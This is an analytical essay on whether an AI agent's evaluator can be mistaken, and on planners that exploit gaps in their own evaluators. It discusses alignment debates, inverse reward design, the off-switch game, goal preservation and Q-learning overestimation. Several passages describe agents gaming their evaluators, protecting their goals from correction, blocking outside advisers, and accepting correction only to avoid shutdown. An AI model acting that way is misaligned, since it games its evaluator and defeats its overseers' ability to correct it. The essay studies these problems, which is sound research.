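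These accounts sort dispositions, as Kripke's problem requires, by counting only the answers given under good conditions. But they don't automatically make plan C an error. Lonnie lacked a fact, whereas the diamond agent already knows that the stones aren't diamonds. If ideal conditions add only information and clear reasoning, the agent will still give C a score of 10,000 under those conditions, and on this proposal its evaluator will be as good as terminal. The score falls only if idealisation also changes how the agent responds to facts it already has. That could happen if the agent tends to revise its test whenever the test and the chemistry disagree, since more time to think would give it more opportunity to make those revisions. If the agent has no such tendency, idealisation won't lower the score.

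Dai found Hebbar's framework tempting but objected that he doesn't know his idealised utility function. He has no specification of coherent extrapolated volition that he would consider safe to optimise, so it is unclear what approximating it would involve. He also asked what he had been doing before he came across the idea on a blog, and added that even if he was supposedly approximating it, he could still decide it was a bad idea and change his mind.

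A person can be committed to an ideal without knowing what it is, just as she can look for the highest mountain in a range without knowing which one it is. But she knows what would make a mountain the highest, and Dai's remark about changing his mind suggests that nobody knows the equivalent about their values. If he can reject any ideal that someone describes to him, then his allegiance was not to that ideal. One could say that it was to whatever he would accept after enough good reflection. That is a claim about how he revises his judgements, so it explains his allegiance by his patterns of revision rather than by U_ideal.

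Dai's alternative starts from those patterns. His evaluation is a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning such as weighing costs and benefits, philosophy, and answers he worked out long ago. He believes some plans can fool it because he has done things he later regretted, and because he sees other people taken in by propaganda and strange ideas. He tries to improve it by looking for patterns in mistakes, working on ethical dilemmas, and talking, selectively, to other people. This gives him plenty of evidence of error but no description of what an error-free evaluation would be. It may be the most realistic picture of how people try to improve their evaluations, but it leaves open whether an "improvement" moves an evaluation closer to some standard or only changes it.

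Another commenter asked Hebbar whether he thought he was trying to approximate such a function himself, whether he had ever refused to assess a plan because he distrusted his judgement rather than because he lacked the time, whether he had ever regretted improving his evaluator, and whether he thought his changes had been moving towards his ideal. The last question is the hardest, because Hebbar could answer it only with the evaluator he had changed.

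In an appendix to his post on "nonrobust" decision-influences, Turner replied that people's ordinary motives explain why they care, without such a function. On his account, an agent that wants diamonds can compare improving its production methods with searching for plans in which a hostile intelligence tricks it. It predicts that the search would lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on its methods.

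Turner's account covers plans that fool the agent about what will happen, but it doesn't cover plan C, because diamond look-alikes may set off the agent's influences as strongly as diamonds do. Turner can call plan C a failure to get diamonds only if something about the agent makes diamonds, rather than look-alikes, what it likes. He does without U_ideal, but he still has to answer Hebbar's question.

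Another difficulty is that there may be no single ideal judgement. Suppose that an agent places stones on a scale by how much they differ from a mined diamond, with very impure diamonds at 2 and look-alikes at 4. It considers each kind of stone once, and accepts a kind if it lies within 2.5 of one that it already accepts. If it meets the impure diamonds first, it accepts them and then the look-alikes, which are only 2 away from the impure diamonds. If it meets the look-alikes first, it rejects them, because they are 4 away from the only kind it accepts so far. Two agents could therefore see the same stones and follow the same rule, and one would value plan C at 10,000 while the other valued it at 0.

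One could require an ideal agent to reconsider its rejections. In this example, it would then accept look-alikes in either order, then a stone at 6, then one at 8, and eventually gravel. Someone has to decide whether reconsidering in this way makes the agent's thinking better or worse.

Several philosophers have raised versions of this worry about people. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move someone differently depending on how they are presented, for instance as a description or a film, and that no presentation is neutral. David Sobel argued in 1994 that living one kind of life can change how well a person appreciates another, so there may be no position from which she can compare them all. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that absorbing all that information might change someone so much that the actual person has little reason to defer to her. In *On the limits of idealized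 values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, considers many ways of idealising a person's attitudes and doubts that anything singles one of them out. He suggests that at some point people have to choose which procedure to trust.

A defender can limit the proposal to cases where the reasonable procedures agree. C is then an error if nearly every way of thinking longer would lead the agent to reject look-alikes, and fine if nearly every way would lead it to accept them. In between, there is no fact of the matter. I think this is the best version of the proposal, but it makes "terminal" and "estimating" the ends of a scale, and many agents would be somewhere in the middle.

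### What the agent would say afterwards

A simpler standard is the second of the two evaluations in the coffee example, the one that the man makes after drinking it. An adviser who has lost a client's money may likewise realise that the risk was much higher than he had thought. If H is the score that the agent gives the result once it has lived with it, the error in the original score is

V(p) − H(result)

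Under this proposal, the agent supplies the standard and doesn't need to imagine an ideal version of itself. Plan C is an error if the agent would score the 10,000 stones lower once it had them than it did beforehand. An agent that only repeats its test wouldn't lower its score, but one that enjoys cutting and polishing diamonds may well do so when it finds that the look-alikes crumble under the wheel.

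But hindsight can be fooled as easily as foresight. Suppose plan H is to make ten stones and then alter the part of the agent that looks back, so that it reports a million. Judged in advance by the number of stones, H scores ten, which is correct. But if plans are judged by the hindsight they produce, H scores a million and wrongly looks like the best plan on the list. In the discussion about whether safety properties must withstand adversarial pressure, Charles Foster argued that people avoid such traps partly by planning in ways that have worked before. Another participant answered that people then need a robust way of telling, looking back, which ways did work.

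Ignoring hindsight that the plan itself has corrupted, which is the obvious repair, requires a way to tell corruption from learning. Tasting coffee also changes the taster, and we think he learned something. Telling the two apart takes a standard for judging changes in the evaluator, which hindsight was supposed to provide.

One proposal for judging long-run plans avoids the largest jumps by having a person judge only one year ahead. The person in 2028 judges whether 2029 went well, and the person in 2029 then judges 2030. Plan H fails this test because the unaltered agent, looking one step ahead, rejects the alteration. Slow changes still get through, because the agent whose purity standard slips by a tenth of a percentage point with each batch would approve of every step.

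A smaller problem is that an agent can't look back on a plan that destroys it, or on plans it never tried. Its judgment in hindsight can also change over time. At the thirtieth kilometre, a runner may regret entering a marathon, then be glad of it the next morning, and the proposal doesn't specify which judgment counts. It seems better to treat hindsight as evidence, as Dai does. Regret is a sign that something went wrong by a standard that still needs describing.

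### What the agent's concept refers to

Foster's own account of valuing diamonds relies on the world outside the agent. He wrote that his concept of diamonds has central features such as hardness, peripheral ones such as engagement rings, and probably some misconceptions. A reputable-looking jeweller could sell him a fake. But the concept is "a pointer grounded in the real world", which he and his surroundings have shaped until it tracks diamonds well enough in the situations he meets. His liking for diamonds attaches to that concept, so he likes diamonds themselves, including ones he would fail to recognise.

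The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended a similar idea about words in 1975. He imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People on Earth in 1750 couldn't have told the two apart, but Putnam held that their word "water" referred only to the liquid around them, because they used it for anything of the same kind as their samples. If they had called the other liquid water, they would have been wrong, and chemists could later have discovered the mistake.

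The most natural way to count plan C as an error is to appeal to what the agent's concept refers to. The agent formed that concept on mined stones, which are carbon crystals. The look-alikes aren't, so the agent's evaluator overrates C by 10,000, whatever the agent would say about it now or later. This also gives the right verdict on plan B, since synthetic diamonds have the same structure as mined ones.

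The quus problem returns, however, because the mined stones belong to many kinds at once. They are carbon crystals, but they are also hard and brilliant stones, things from underground, and things that pass the test. Putnam's "same kind" helps only if something determines which kind is meant. Speakers may care about the hidden structure that explains how water behaves, but they don't always care about hidden structure. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and people still call both jade. An agent interested in sparkle might react the same way to the chemist's news about its stones.

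In the same discussion, the other participant asked Foster what distinguishes an agent that makes diamonds from one that makes look-alikes, if its value function gives both a high score. Foster answered that the agent comes out of training wanting the things it knows as diamonds and tries to find out how to get them. It might look up the word "diamond", or ask about hard, brilliant stones or stones that people give at weddings. Nearly everything it finds will be about diamonds, and at best the answers will resolve the ambiguity in its concept. Foster granted that one could fool an agent that still couldn't tell the two apart, but he didn't see why it would make look-alikes rather than diamonds.

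This helps with an ignorant agent, but the one that chooses plan C already knows the facts. Foster was deceived about his fake ring and would want his money back, whereas the diamond agent hasn't been deceived about anything. An appeal to reference therefore has to show that the agent's *evaluator*, and not just its world model, has a concept that refers to diamonds. The clearest evidence would be deference. If the agent lets a jeweller's ruling change its scores, it is treating "diamond" as a word whose meaning its own test doesn't settle. If it never defers like this, it is hard to see why its scores should refer to carbon crystals.

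### What the agent wants to be moved by

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) places the deeper standard inside the agent, in the desires people have about their own desires. Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug and hates the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire of his, but one he doesn't want to act on. Frankfurt thought this made it reasonable for the addict to say that the force moving him is not his own.

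Turner gives an example with the same structure. A man is kind and considerate except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself and isn't already in the house, he will stay away and try to get rid of the tendency, which he doesn't endorse. Inside the house, he does exactly what his strongest influence favours, but his other values give us a reason to call this a failure. So Turner can allow for something like a mistake in one's values without any idealised function, by treating it as a conflict between influences, some of which the agent would remove.

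An evaluator would be an estimate, or at least could be wrong, if the agent had a higher-order attitude that let it reject the evaluator's verdict. For example, plan C is an error if the diamond agent would prefer to be an agent that scores C at 0.

This is easy to misapply. The agent with the terminal test would rather keep that test than switch to one that only real diamonds pass, for the same reason that it doesn't consult the jeweller. So it endorses its evaluator, but it would endorse any evaluator it had, as long as replacing that evaluator would lead to fewer of the things it counts. Endorsement is informative only if it comes from an attitude that is somewhat independent of the evaluator under review.

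An independent evaluator faces a problem that Gary Watson raised against Frankfurt in 1975. A desire about desires is still a desire, so we need a reason to think it represents the agent when a craving doesn't. Adding a third level of desires only postpones the problem. Sometimes the higher level is also the one that is wrong. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and is ashamed of the sympathy that stops him, but few readers think the shame reflects his deeper values.

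If the diamond agent had a second level of preferences, its evaluator would not be all that motivates it. That is enough to reject the sceptic's first premise, but not to show that the scores are *about* anything, because a conflict between two preferences may have no right answer. Lewis's account combines second-order desires with ideal conditions. For him, to value something is to desire to desire it, and ideal conditions determine which of those second-order desires count. His account therefore also faces the problems with ideal conditions.

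### What an observer could look for

Each proposal predicts a difference in behaviour between an agent whose evaluator is estimating and one whose evaluator is terminal.

| What settles the standard | If the evaluator is estimating | If it is terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement under better conditions | The score for C falls with longer thought, in whatever order the agent learns things | The score changes only if the predicted outcome does, or the agent corrects its arithmetic |
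| Hindsight | After living with the look-alikes, the agent scores similar plans lower | The stones please it as much as it expected |
| Reference | A jeweller's ruling that the stones don't count makes it recount | It accepts the ruling as a fact about the word "diamond" and keeps its score |
| Endorsement | It gives up stones, as its present test counts them, to be rid of the test | It changes the test only to get more stones that pass the present one |

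Some agents will pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an agent might defer to jewellers about what a diamond is but never regret choosing a stone. Its evaluator would be an estimate if reference settles the standard and terminal if hindsight does, so an observer would have to say which she meant. An evaluator can also be an estimate in one respect and terminal in another. The agent's way of identifying diamonds may be its best guess at which stones are diamonds, while its liking for diamonds is not a guess at anything.

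A useful measure is how many diamonds an agent would give up for advice. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that look-alikes are worth nothing by its own values, and that a jeweller could tell it whether they are. Without advice, it chooses plan C, which it values at 5,000 on average. With advice, it still chooses C if the look-alikes count, but if they don't, it makes 300 diamonds instead of ending up with nothing. The advice is therefore worth half of 300, or 150 diamonds. An agent with a terminal test would give up nothing for advice, because nothing the jeweller said could change what the stones are worth to it.

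How an agent responds to correction can mislead us about its values. An agent might accept a correction because it expects its owners to switch it off otherwise, and an agent that cares about real diamonds might refuse one because it suspects the jeweller of lying. There is also a value-based version of quus, in which the agent terminally values stones that pass its test *and that no jeweller has rejected*. When a jeweller rejects the look-alikes, this agent lowers its score at once, exactly as an estimator would. Before the ruling, though, the estimator would give up resources to hear the jeweller's opinion, while this agent would give up resources to keep him out of the factory, because it gains nothing from his opinion and could lose 10,000 stones.

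## How an agent can correct its own evaluator, and what limits this

An agent whose scores are estimates has a reason to guard against their errors. It can avoid searches that would cause its evaluator to make mistakes, or it can improve the evaluator. Turner's answer to the puzzle relies mostly on avoidance.

### Declining a search

A commenter on one of Turner's posts considered a program that lists every plan, grades each one and returns the one with the highest grade. The program predicts the results of carrying out each plan, but not the results of choosing plans this way. The commenter argued that if it also predicted that, it would expect the method to return a plan that fooled the grader, and would give the method up.

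An agent can make this second prediction without having met any of the plans that would fool it.

1. It treats a method of searching as one more thing it could do, like mining or building a furnace.
2. It predicts what sort of plan the search would return, using what it knows about its own errors.
3. It predicts what would follow from carrying out that plan, and scores the result with its present evaluator.
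4. It compares this score with the scores of its other options, which include narrower searches.

The third step lets an evaluator judge its own errors. Suppose some plans convince anyone who studies them that they will yield a fortune in diamonds, but actually yield none. An agent that studies such a plan gives it an enormous score. But the same agent gives a score of zero to "carry out some plan that would convince me and yield nothing", because that outcome contains no diamonds.

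The agent can also work out how widely to search. Say that one plan in a million is a trick, and that a search containing a trick always returns it. Otherwise, a search of n plans yields 100 + 100 × log₁₀(n) diamonds, so searching ten times as widely adds 100 diamonds. The average yield is

(100 + 100 × log₁₀(n)) × (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n

| Plans searched | Yield without a trick | Chance of no trick | Average yield |
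|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 99.99% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 99% | 495 |
| 100,000 | 600 | 90% | 543 |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | 37% | 258 |
| 10,000,000 | 800 | 0.005% | 0.04 |

An agent that knew these figures would choose the search of 100,000 plans. It would accept a one-in-ten chance of being fooled, because it would have to give up too many diamonds to avoid that risk.

The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of how often it gets fooled. If it thought one plan in a billion was a trick, it would expect a search of 100 million plans to yield 814 diamonds on average. It would prefer that search to any in the table, and would almost certainly get nothing.

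An agent that understands its own decisions a little can stick to plans that it is unlikely to misjudge badly. In the document thread, Turner's correspondent thought that knowing about the optimizer's curse changes nothing, because an agent should still take the approach it predicts will work best. Turner answered that "a small error is not the same as a maximal error". For example, someone who is grumpy while considering one of three research projects may pass over the best of them, which does little harm.

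### Turner's reflective planner

Turner's rough program, which draws five modifications of its plan at a time and adopts improvements, carries out a condensed version of these steps. It starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a function that Turner calls the diamond shard to score the predicted consequences of each modification. It then executes the resulting plan, which may be to run another search with a different method and starting point. Plans about what to think therefore go through the same check as plans about furnaces. Turner presents the program as a first attempt that leaves a lot out.

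We can test the program on two versions of plan C. In the first, the look-alikes are glass. The agent scores them highly only if its prediction leaves out their material, as a hurried prediction might. If it considers the material, it scores them at zero. In the second, the look-alikes are cubic zirconia, and the agent scores them as diamonds however long it thinks, either because its world model has one concept for both materials or because its evaluator ignores the difference.

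Suppose the agent's current plan is to mine 100 diamonds. One proposed modification is to skim every known recipe and carry out whichever appears to yield the most diamonds. The world model predicts that this hurried search will pick a recipe for glass and produce 0 diamonds, so the agent rejects the proposal. Another proposal is to spend a month improving the furnace, which should lead to 300 synthetic diamonds. The agent adopts it and never looks at a glass recipe.

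With zirconia, the same check leads the agent to the exploit. The agent predicts that a search for cheap recipes will return one for zirconia, scores the result at 10,000, and starts the search. Thinking about its own planning doesn't help, because the agent judges methods of planning with the same function that has the gap. Reflection can correct a careless prediction in this program, but not an evaluator that gives the same wrong answer after careful thought.

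The program will even adopt a plan that produces glass, if one of the five modifications is to make 10,000 hard, clear, brilliant stones and the prediction doesn't mention glass. Turner accepts that something can fool a diamond shard, but claims that the shard won't favour a plan to fool itself.

The program surprised Rohin Shah because it looked to him like an ordinary planner that searches for high scores. He asked what would have to change to turn it into a grader-optimizer. Turner first suggested replacing the function that scores diamonds with one that scores the diamond evaluator's output. Shah replied that the planner would be the same in both versions, and that both would depend on either the world model or the evaluator to notice deceptive plans. If the evaluator gave low scores to plans that would trick it later, the second version might work well too.

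Turner then revised his answer, saying that the part that proposes plans would also be different. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist grade plans differently and also think of different ones, because they have spent their lives learning about different things. An agent rewarded in training for raising the evaluator's output would readily think of studying the evaluator's code, while one rewarded for diamonds seldom would. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this makes safety depend on the agent's training history, which Turner's argument about motives had left out. Shah seems to be right about the program, since the code that checks proposals can't distinguish the two agents' intentions. The diamond agent is protected from the careless glass plan because its generator rarely proposes it.

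Turner also criticises Arbital's article on building a diamond maximizer, which suggests setting some difficulties aside by starting with an agent that doesn't reflect. Turner thinks this removes the part of the agent that would have solved the problem. The glass example supports him, but the zirconia example is just as hard for a reflective agent.

### Whether a capable planner would find the look-alikes

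In the discussion of whether safety properties must withstand adversarial pressure, Charles Foster and another participant argued about an agent that values diamond look-alikes as much as real diamonds. They agreed that the look-alikes, which they called "Liemonds", would be much easier to make in bulk.

Foster thinks of planning as a tool that takes a goal as input. A person uses it to find a route to a bar or a way to get promoted, and sometimes rejects the plan as too extreme. An agent that wants diamonds asks for ways to get diamonds. The plans it receives tend to score highly with its evaluator, but only as a side effect. If it asked for a way to maximise its evaluator's output, it would get a plan that exploits the evaluator, but Foster sees no reason to expect it to ask for that.

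His opponent replied that the agent doesn't have to ask. Suppose it is choosing whether to simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds or research look-alikes. Being reflective, it sees that a hostile superintelligence might manipulate it, so it rejects the simulation. It chooses the look-alikes because they take fewer resources to make and it values them just as much. The opponent called avoiding the simulation "a minor victory". The example of the man who values saving lives and decides to help people upload their minds was meant to make the same point, because his control over his own thoughts didn't keep the new idea out.

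Foster thought the agent would come across far more diamonds than look-alikes. Each success would strengthen the habits that led to it, so the agent would get better at finding real ones. That should happen if people reward only real diamonds. But if the agent learns from its own scores, a single batch of 10,000 look-alikes could reinforce the wrong habits 33 times as strongly as a batch of 300 synthetic diamonds would reinforce the right ones.

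The opponent compared the look-alike plans to 1,000 needles in a haystack. He or she argued that good planning habits might remove all but five, but that an optimizer is good at finding needles, and restrictions severe enough to stop it would also make it useless. Foster replied that the agent is looking for diamonds, not needles.

They then discussed particular designs. One of them samples a possible future h, which includes the agent's own action, with probability

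P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Z

where T sets how strongly the agent favours high scores and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Foster agreed that this agent would need an evaluator without exploitable gaps. Even with T at 1,000, a future with 10,000 look-alikes would be about 16,000 times as likely as one with 300 diamonds, if the agent considered both. But he doubted that anyone could build a competent agent this way, since it would have to score possible futures before knowing which were worth considering. His opponent thought that it could approximate the calculation.

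Foster preferred to think about designs in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network scores situations and trains the actor. The actor follows habits that the critic strengthened during training, rather than running the critic on every plan. If it never made counterfeit money in training, the critic never reinforced doing so. Foster's opponent answered that the critic's mistakes can still affect the actor. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the actor will learn to prefer blue, and when it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may paint its diamonds without needing to inspect the critic.

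Foster also compared planning with generating pictures of faces. If a model that has learned what faces look like generates 10,000 images, and a program keeps the five that a face detector rates highest, he would bet that all five show faces, even if some strange pattern would have scored higher. His opponent accepted that this might work up to a point. Choosing the best of 10,000 images applies about 13 bits of selection (10,000 is roughly 2^13.3). The method is safe as long as finding an image that fools the detector among the generator's outputs takes more selection than that, but neither knew how much it would take.

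Foster gives good reasons to expect that an agent will seldom think of look-alikes. But if the agent can't tell them from diamonds, his argument doesn't explain why it would refuse a look-alike plan once it has thought of one. The rarity of such thoughts is limited protection if the agent works for a long time. If it has one chance in 1,000 of thinking of zirconia on any given day, it will probably do so within two years.

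### An agent that doubts its evaluator

The zirconia agent is sure of its scores. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to build a less confident agent in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths, but doesn't mention lava because there was none where she tested it. A robot that takes her instructions literally will drive through lava. Theirs treats the instructions as evidence about what she wants:

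P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, test conditions) × P(true goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is large if the stated goal would have led to good behaviour, judged by the true goal, in the conditions the designer had in mind.

Suppose the diamond agent's designer wrote her test while thinking about mines, where every stone that passes is a diamond. In a mine, the test works equally well whether she wants diamonds or sparkling stones, so her choice of test isn't evidence for either goal. Reading the test therefore doesn't change the agent's opinion about factory stones, and the agent remains uncertain about the cases she didn't consider.

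If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that look-alikes count, plan C is worth 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 diamonds on average. That is a tenth of C's score without the uncertainty, but the agent still chooses C because plan B yields only 300 diamonds, which count either way.

Now suppose the agent can ask the designer first, at a cost of 10 diamonds. If look-alikes count, it carries out plan C, and if they don't, it carries out plan B. Asking is worth

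0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 10,000 − 10 = 1,260

which beats both C and B. The same calculation gives different results at other levels of confidence.

| Chance that look-alikes count | Best plan without asking | Average value | Average value if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | B | 300 | 295 |
| 1% | B | 300 | 387 |
| 10% | C | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| 50% | C | 5,000 | 5,140 |
| 99% | C | 9,900 | 9,893 |

The agent asks whether look-alikes count if it thinks the probability that they do is between about 0.1% and 97%. Outside that range, it is so sure of the answer that asking isn't worthwhile. An agent that is wrongly 99% sure that look-alikes count will therefore make them without asking, just as an agent with a terminal evaluator would.

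The agent also has to trust the answer enough to act on it. Suppose the designer answers wrongly 30% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If she says that look-alikes don't count, the agent's confidence that they do falls only from 10% to 4.5%. Plan C is then worth 455, so the agent would go ahead despite her answer and has no reason to ask. In this example, asking is useless if she is wrong more than about 22% of the time.

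*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always judges correctly, letting her decide is at least as good for the robot as its other options, because she stops it only when its action would do harm. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer of its goal or less sure of her judgement. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Sören Mindermann and colleagues, the agent takes a more active part by asking the designer to choose between possible reward functions. It picks the questions it expects to learn most from.

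Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans cautiously rather than relying on asking. It chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across the goals it considers plausible. With this method, the diamond agent would choose plan B, since C might be worth 0. But the choice depends heavily on which goals the agent considers plausible. If the designer might want only mined stones, B could be worth 0 too, and the agent would choose plan A, with its 100 mined diamonds. If she might not want stones at all, every plan is worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent has no reason to do anything.

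Another Arbital article, on "fully updated deference", raises a deeper problem. An agent that is uncertain about its goal defers to people because it expects to learn from them, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it expects to. This doesn't matter much if its rule for interpreting the evidence was right, because it will then know what people want. But if the rule was wrong, the agent may become confident in the wrong goal and treat people's objections as something it has already taken into account.

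### Evaluators that their owners protect

An agent with a terminal evaluator has no reason to ask anyone about that evaluator, and usually has a reason to protect it. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any agent with goals will try to keep those goals from changing. He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. Beforehand, the agent can predict that the change would lead it to destroy the books it now cares about, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

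Whether an agent reasons like this depends on how it scores the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) distinguishes three ways of scoring it, which lead agents to respond differently when they can rewrite the diamond test so that gravel counts.

| Agent | How it scores the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Uses whatever evaluator it will have afterwards | Rewrites the test and collects gravel |
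| Ignorant | Doesn't predict that a rewrite would change its later choices | May rewrite the test without seeing any harm in it |
| Realistic | Predicts its later choices and scores them with its present evaluator | Keeps the test |

The realistic agent seems the safest, and Everitt and colleagues' results support this for an agent that predicts and plans perfectly. But the reasoning that leads it to refuse the gravel also leads it to refuse the jeweller's correction, because its present evaluator scores the correction as a loss even when it is an improvement. The agent should be willing to give up as many as 9,700 stones (the difference between plans C and B) to stop someone from correcting it.

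An agent that treats its test as an estimate also protects a goal, its concern for diamonds, but it can give up the test for the sake of that concern. So goal preservation prevents correction only when the goal itself needs correcting. Omohundro allows exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might change its goal if other agents could read it and would treat the agent better with a different one, or if storing part of the goal took more resources than that part was worth. Neither exception gives the agent a reason to fix the gap in its test.

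### When the correcting judgement has the same flaw

If an agent uses one judgement to correct another, the correcting judgement also needs to be checked. A third judgement could check it, but that one would need checking too. In practice the agent has to stop somewhere, so the last judgement it relies on goes unchecked.

More checks help if they fail in different ways. If two tests each miss a tenth of the look-alikes, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. A commenter on one of Turner's posts proposed scoring plans with many graders, trained from different starting points or on different information, and preferring plans on which they agree. But graders that have all learned from mined stones may make the same mistake about zirconia. The commenter suspected that a superintelligence could exploit even a large group of graders.

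Checks from outside the agent are less likely to share its flaws, because outsiders like the jeweller didn't learn what a diamond is from the agent's examples. But the agent has to decide which outsiders to believe, and it can choose badly if its judgement is flawed. If it looks for experts whose verdicts usually match its own test, it will prefer those who share its blind spot.

Each revision may look like an improvement to the agent that makes it, so repeated correction can also turn into drift, like that of the agent whose purity standard slipped a little with each batch. Foster suggested that an agent that cares about diamonds would foresee this drift. Before accepting slightly impure stones, it might look for a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again.

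A commitment like this protects the agent's mistakes along with its values. If its early idea of a diamond required the stone to be mined, a permanent commitment to that idea would stop the agent from accepting the synthetic diamonds in plan B. With no commitment, it may end up accepting gravel as diamond. To choose how much change to allow, the agent needs to know which of its current beliefs about diamonds are wrong, but that is what it was trying to find out.

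Turner addressed part of this worry in an imaginary exchange with the AI researcher Nate Soares. The imagined Soares objects that becoming smarter means considering more options, which brings back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that leads it to delude itself. The imagined Soares replies that the AI then has to solve the alignment problem for its own successors. Turner doesn't deny this, but he thinks the AI would have advantages that people lack. It may have them in the engineering, but they don't help if its idea of a diamond is already wrong, because it would pass the mistake on to its successors.

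### Narrower search or a better evaluator

Wei Dai's two remedies for his own fallible judgement were to adjust his search and to improve his evaluation. Narrowing the search becomes harder as the agent takes on more work. Dai pointed out that people who consider only a few plans at a time still fall for cults and strange ideologies, some of which began as honest attempts to answer hard questions. An AI that did the intellectual work of a whole society might have to search as much as the society does. If a million people each consider ten plans a day, and one plan in a million is a trick, about ten people a day will meet one. Most of these tricks do limited damage, because other people ignore them. A single agent that considered all ten million plans and carried out the highest-scoring one would pick a trick almost every day.

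Turner agreed that he had probably underestimated how common dangerous thoughts are. But he thought that most of the pressure on people to believe strange things comes from other people, and that an agent that plans carefully would avoid searching where it expected to be fooled. To do that, the agent has to recognise those parts of the search in advance, which is easy for "simulate a hostile superintelligence" and hard for a plausible recipe for stones.

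Foster's opponent imagined an agent that finds a flaw in its evaluator every 100 steps of training and exploits it until people's feedback repairs the evaluator 50 steps later. During those 50 steps, training rewards the planner's habit of trying odd tricks. The repair corrects the evaluator but doesn't discourage the habit, so the planner looks for the next flaw. Foster thought that habits that produce diamonds would be rewarded more over time and gradually replace the tricks. His opponent suggested also penalising the planner for choosing plans that the evaluator had overrated, but expected this to make the planner worse at exploring. The opponent also doubted that the planner's lesson would carry over to new situations any better than the evaluator's own corrections would.

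Dai thought an evaluator could do a lot to improve itself if it had time. Turner had described people who spend 5,000 years judging how many diamonds a plan would produce, and said the plan could still hack them as they read it. Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers without looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would report an error and not read it. Turner answered that the plan would still hack the resulting procedure unless it was perfectly robust. Refusing to read the plan protects an evaluator that knows it can't judge the plan safely, but not one that wrongly believes its upgrades have worked.

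Hebbar also asked Dai by what standard an upgraded evaluator would be better. The standard could be considered judgement, hindsight, what the agent's concept refers to, or what the agent endorses, but the agent has to use its present judgement to apply any of them. Dai suggested studying what makes reasoning correct, so that people and AI systems could think any thought safely, or at least know which thoughts are dangerous. This would let them tell an improvement from a mere change. It is a philosophical research programme, and Dai didn't claim to know how it would turn out.

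## What experiments show about systems that search against their own evaluators

The diamond agent is imaginary, so whoever describes it can decide whether its scores are estimates, but nobody can do that for a real system. Researchers can instead let a real system choose by its own scores and then compare those scores with a second measure, such as the points it wins in a video game or the marks human readers give its essays. The comparison shows how inaccurate the scores become when the system searches for high ones. Whether the mistake is the system's own is a separate question, and the answer varies between experiments.

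### Forecasts of reward

In Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, an agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. After every step, the agent moves its estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, b), over the actions b available in s′

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Only r and s′ come from outside. The rest of the target is the agent's own highest estimate for the next step.

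Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced many failures of learning to this maximum. Suppose that n actions are equally good and that the agent's estimates of them are off by random amounts between −ε and +ε. The target is then too high by an average of

γ × ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With five actions and an ε of 0.1, the overestimate comes to 0.067 × γ. This is the optimizer's curse, but here the agent also learns from the inflated value and passes it back to earlier states.

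Small errors in value estimates can be enough to make learning fail. If an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 60 steps away, the true values of neighbouring states near the start differ by at most about 0.006, whatever the discount factor. A slightly larger overestimate can put them in the wrong order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions, an ε above 0.0094 would make learning fail in their worst case. They also trained a simulated robot to steer around an obstacle to a goal, with a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding. In one of the less successful versions, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the robot could never earn more than 1.

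Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, looked for the same effect in DQN, a neural network that had learned to play many Atari games as well as people do. DQN takes in the last four frames of a game and estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action. The researchers trained it on 200 million frames of each game and compared its estimates during training with the discounted reward that the best trained version actually collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor* they became enormous, and DQN's scores fell when the overestimation began. In *Pong* the overestimate was slight and DQN played perfectly.

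The games are deterministic, so chance can't explain the gap. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that estimation errors alone are enough to cause overestimation. Suppose that m actions all have the same true value, and that the errors in the agent's estimates average zero while their squares average C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, if five actions are each worth 10 and the agent rates them at 11, 11, 11, 11 and 6, the errors average zero and C is 4. The formula gives a minimum overestimate of 1, which matches the agent's highest estimate of 11.

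Their remedy uses two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to score it. Let Q₁ be the current network and Q₂ an older copy of it. Double DQN replaces the target with

r + γ × Q₂(s′, b*), where b* is the action that Q₁ rates highest

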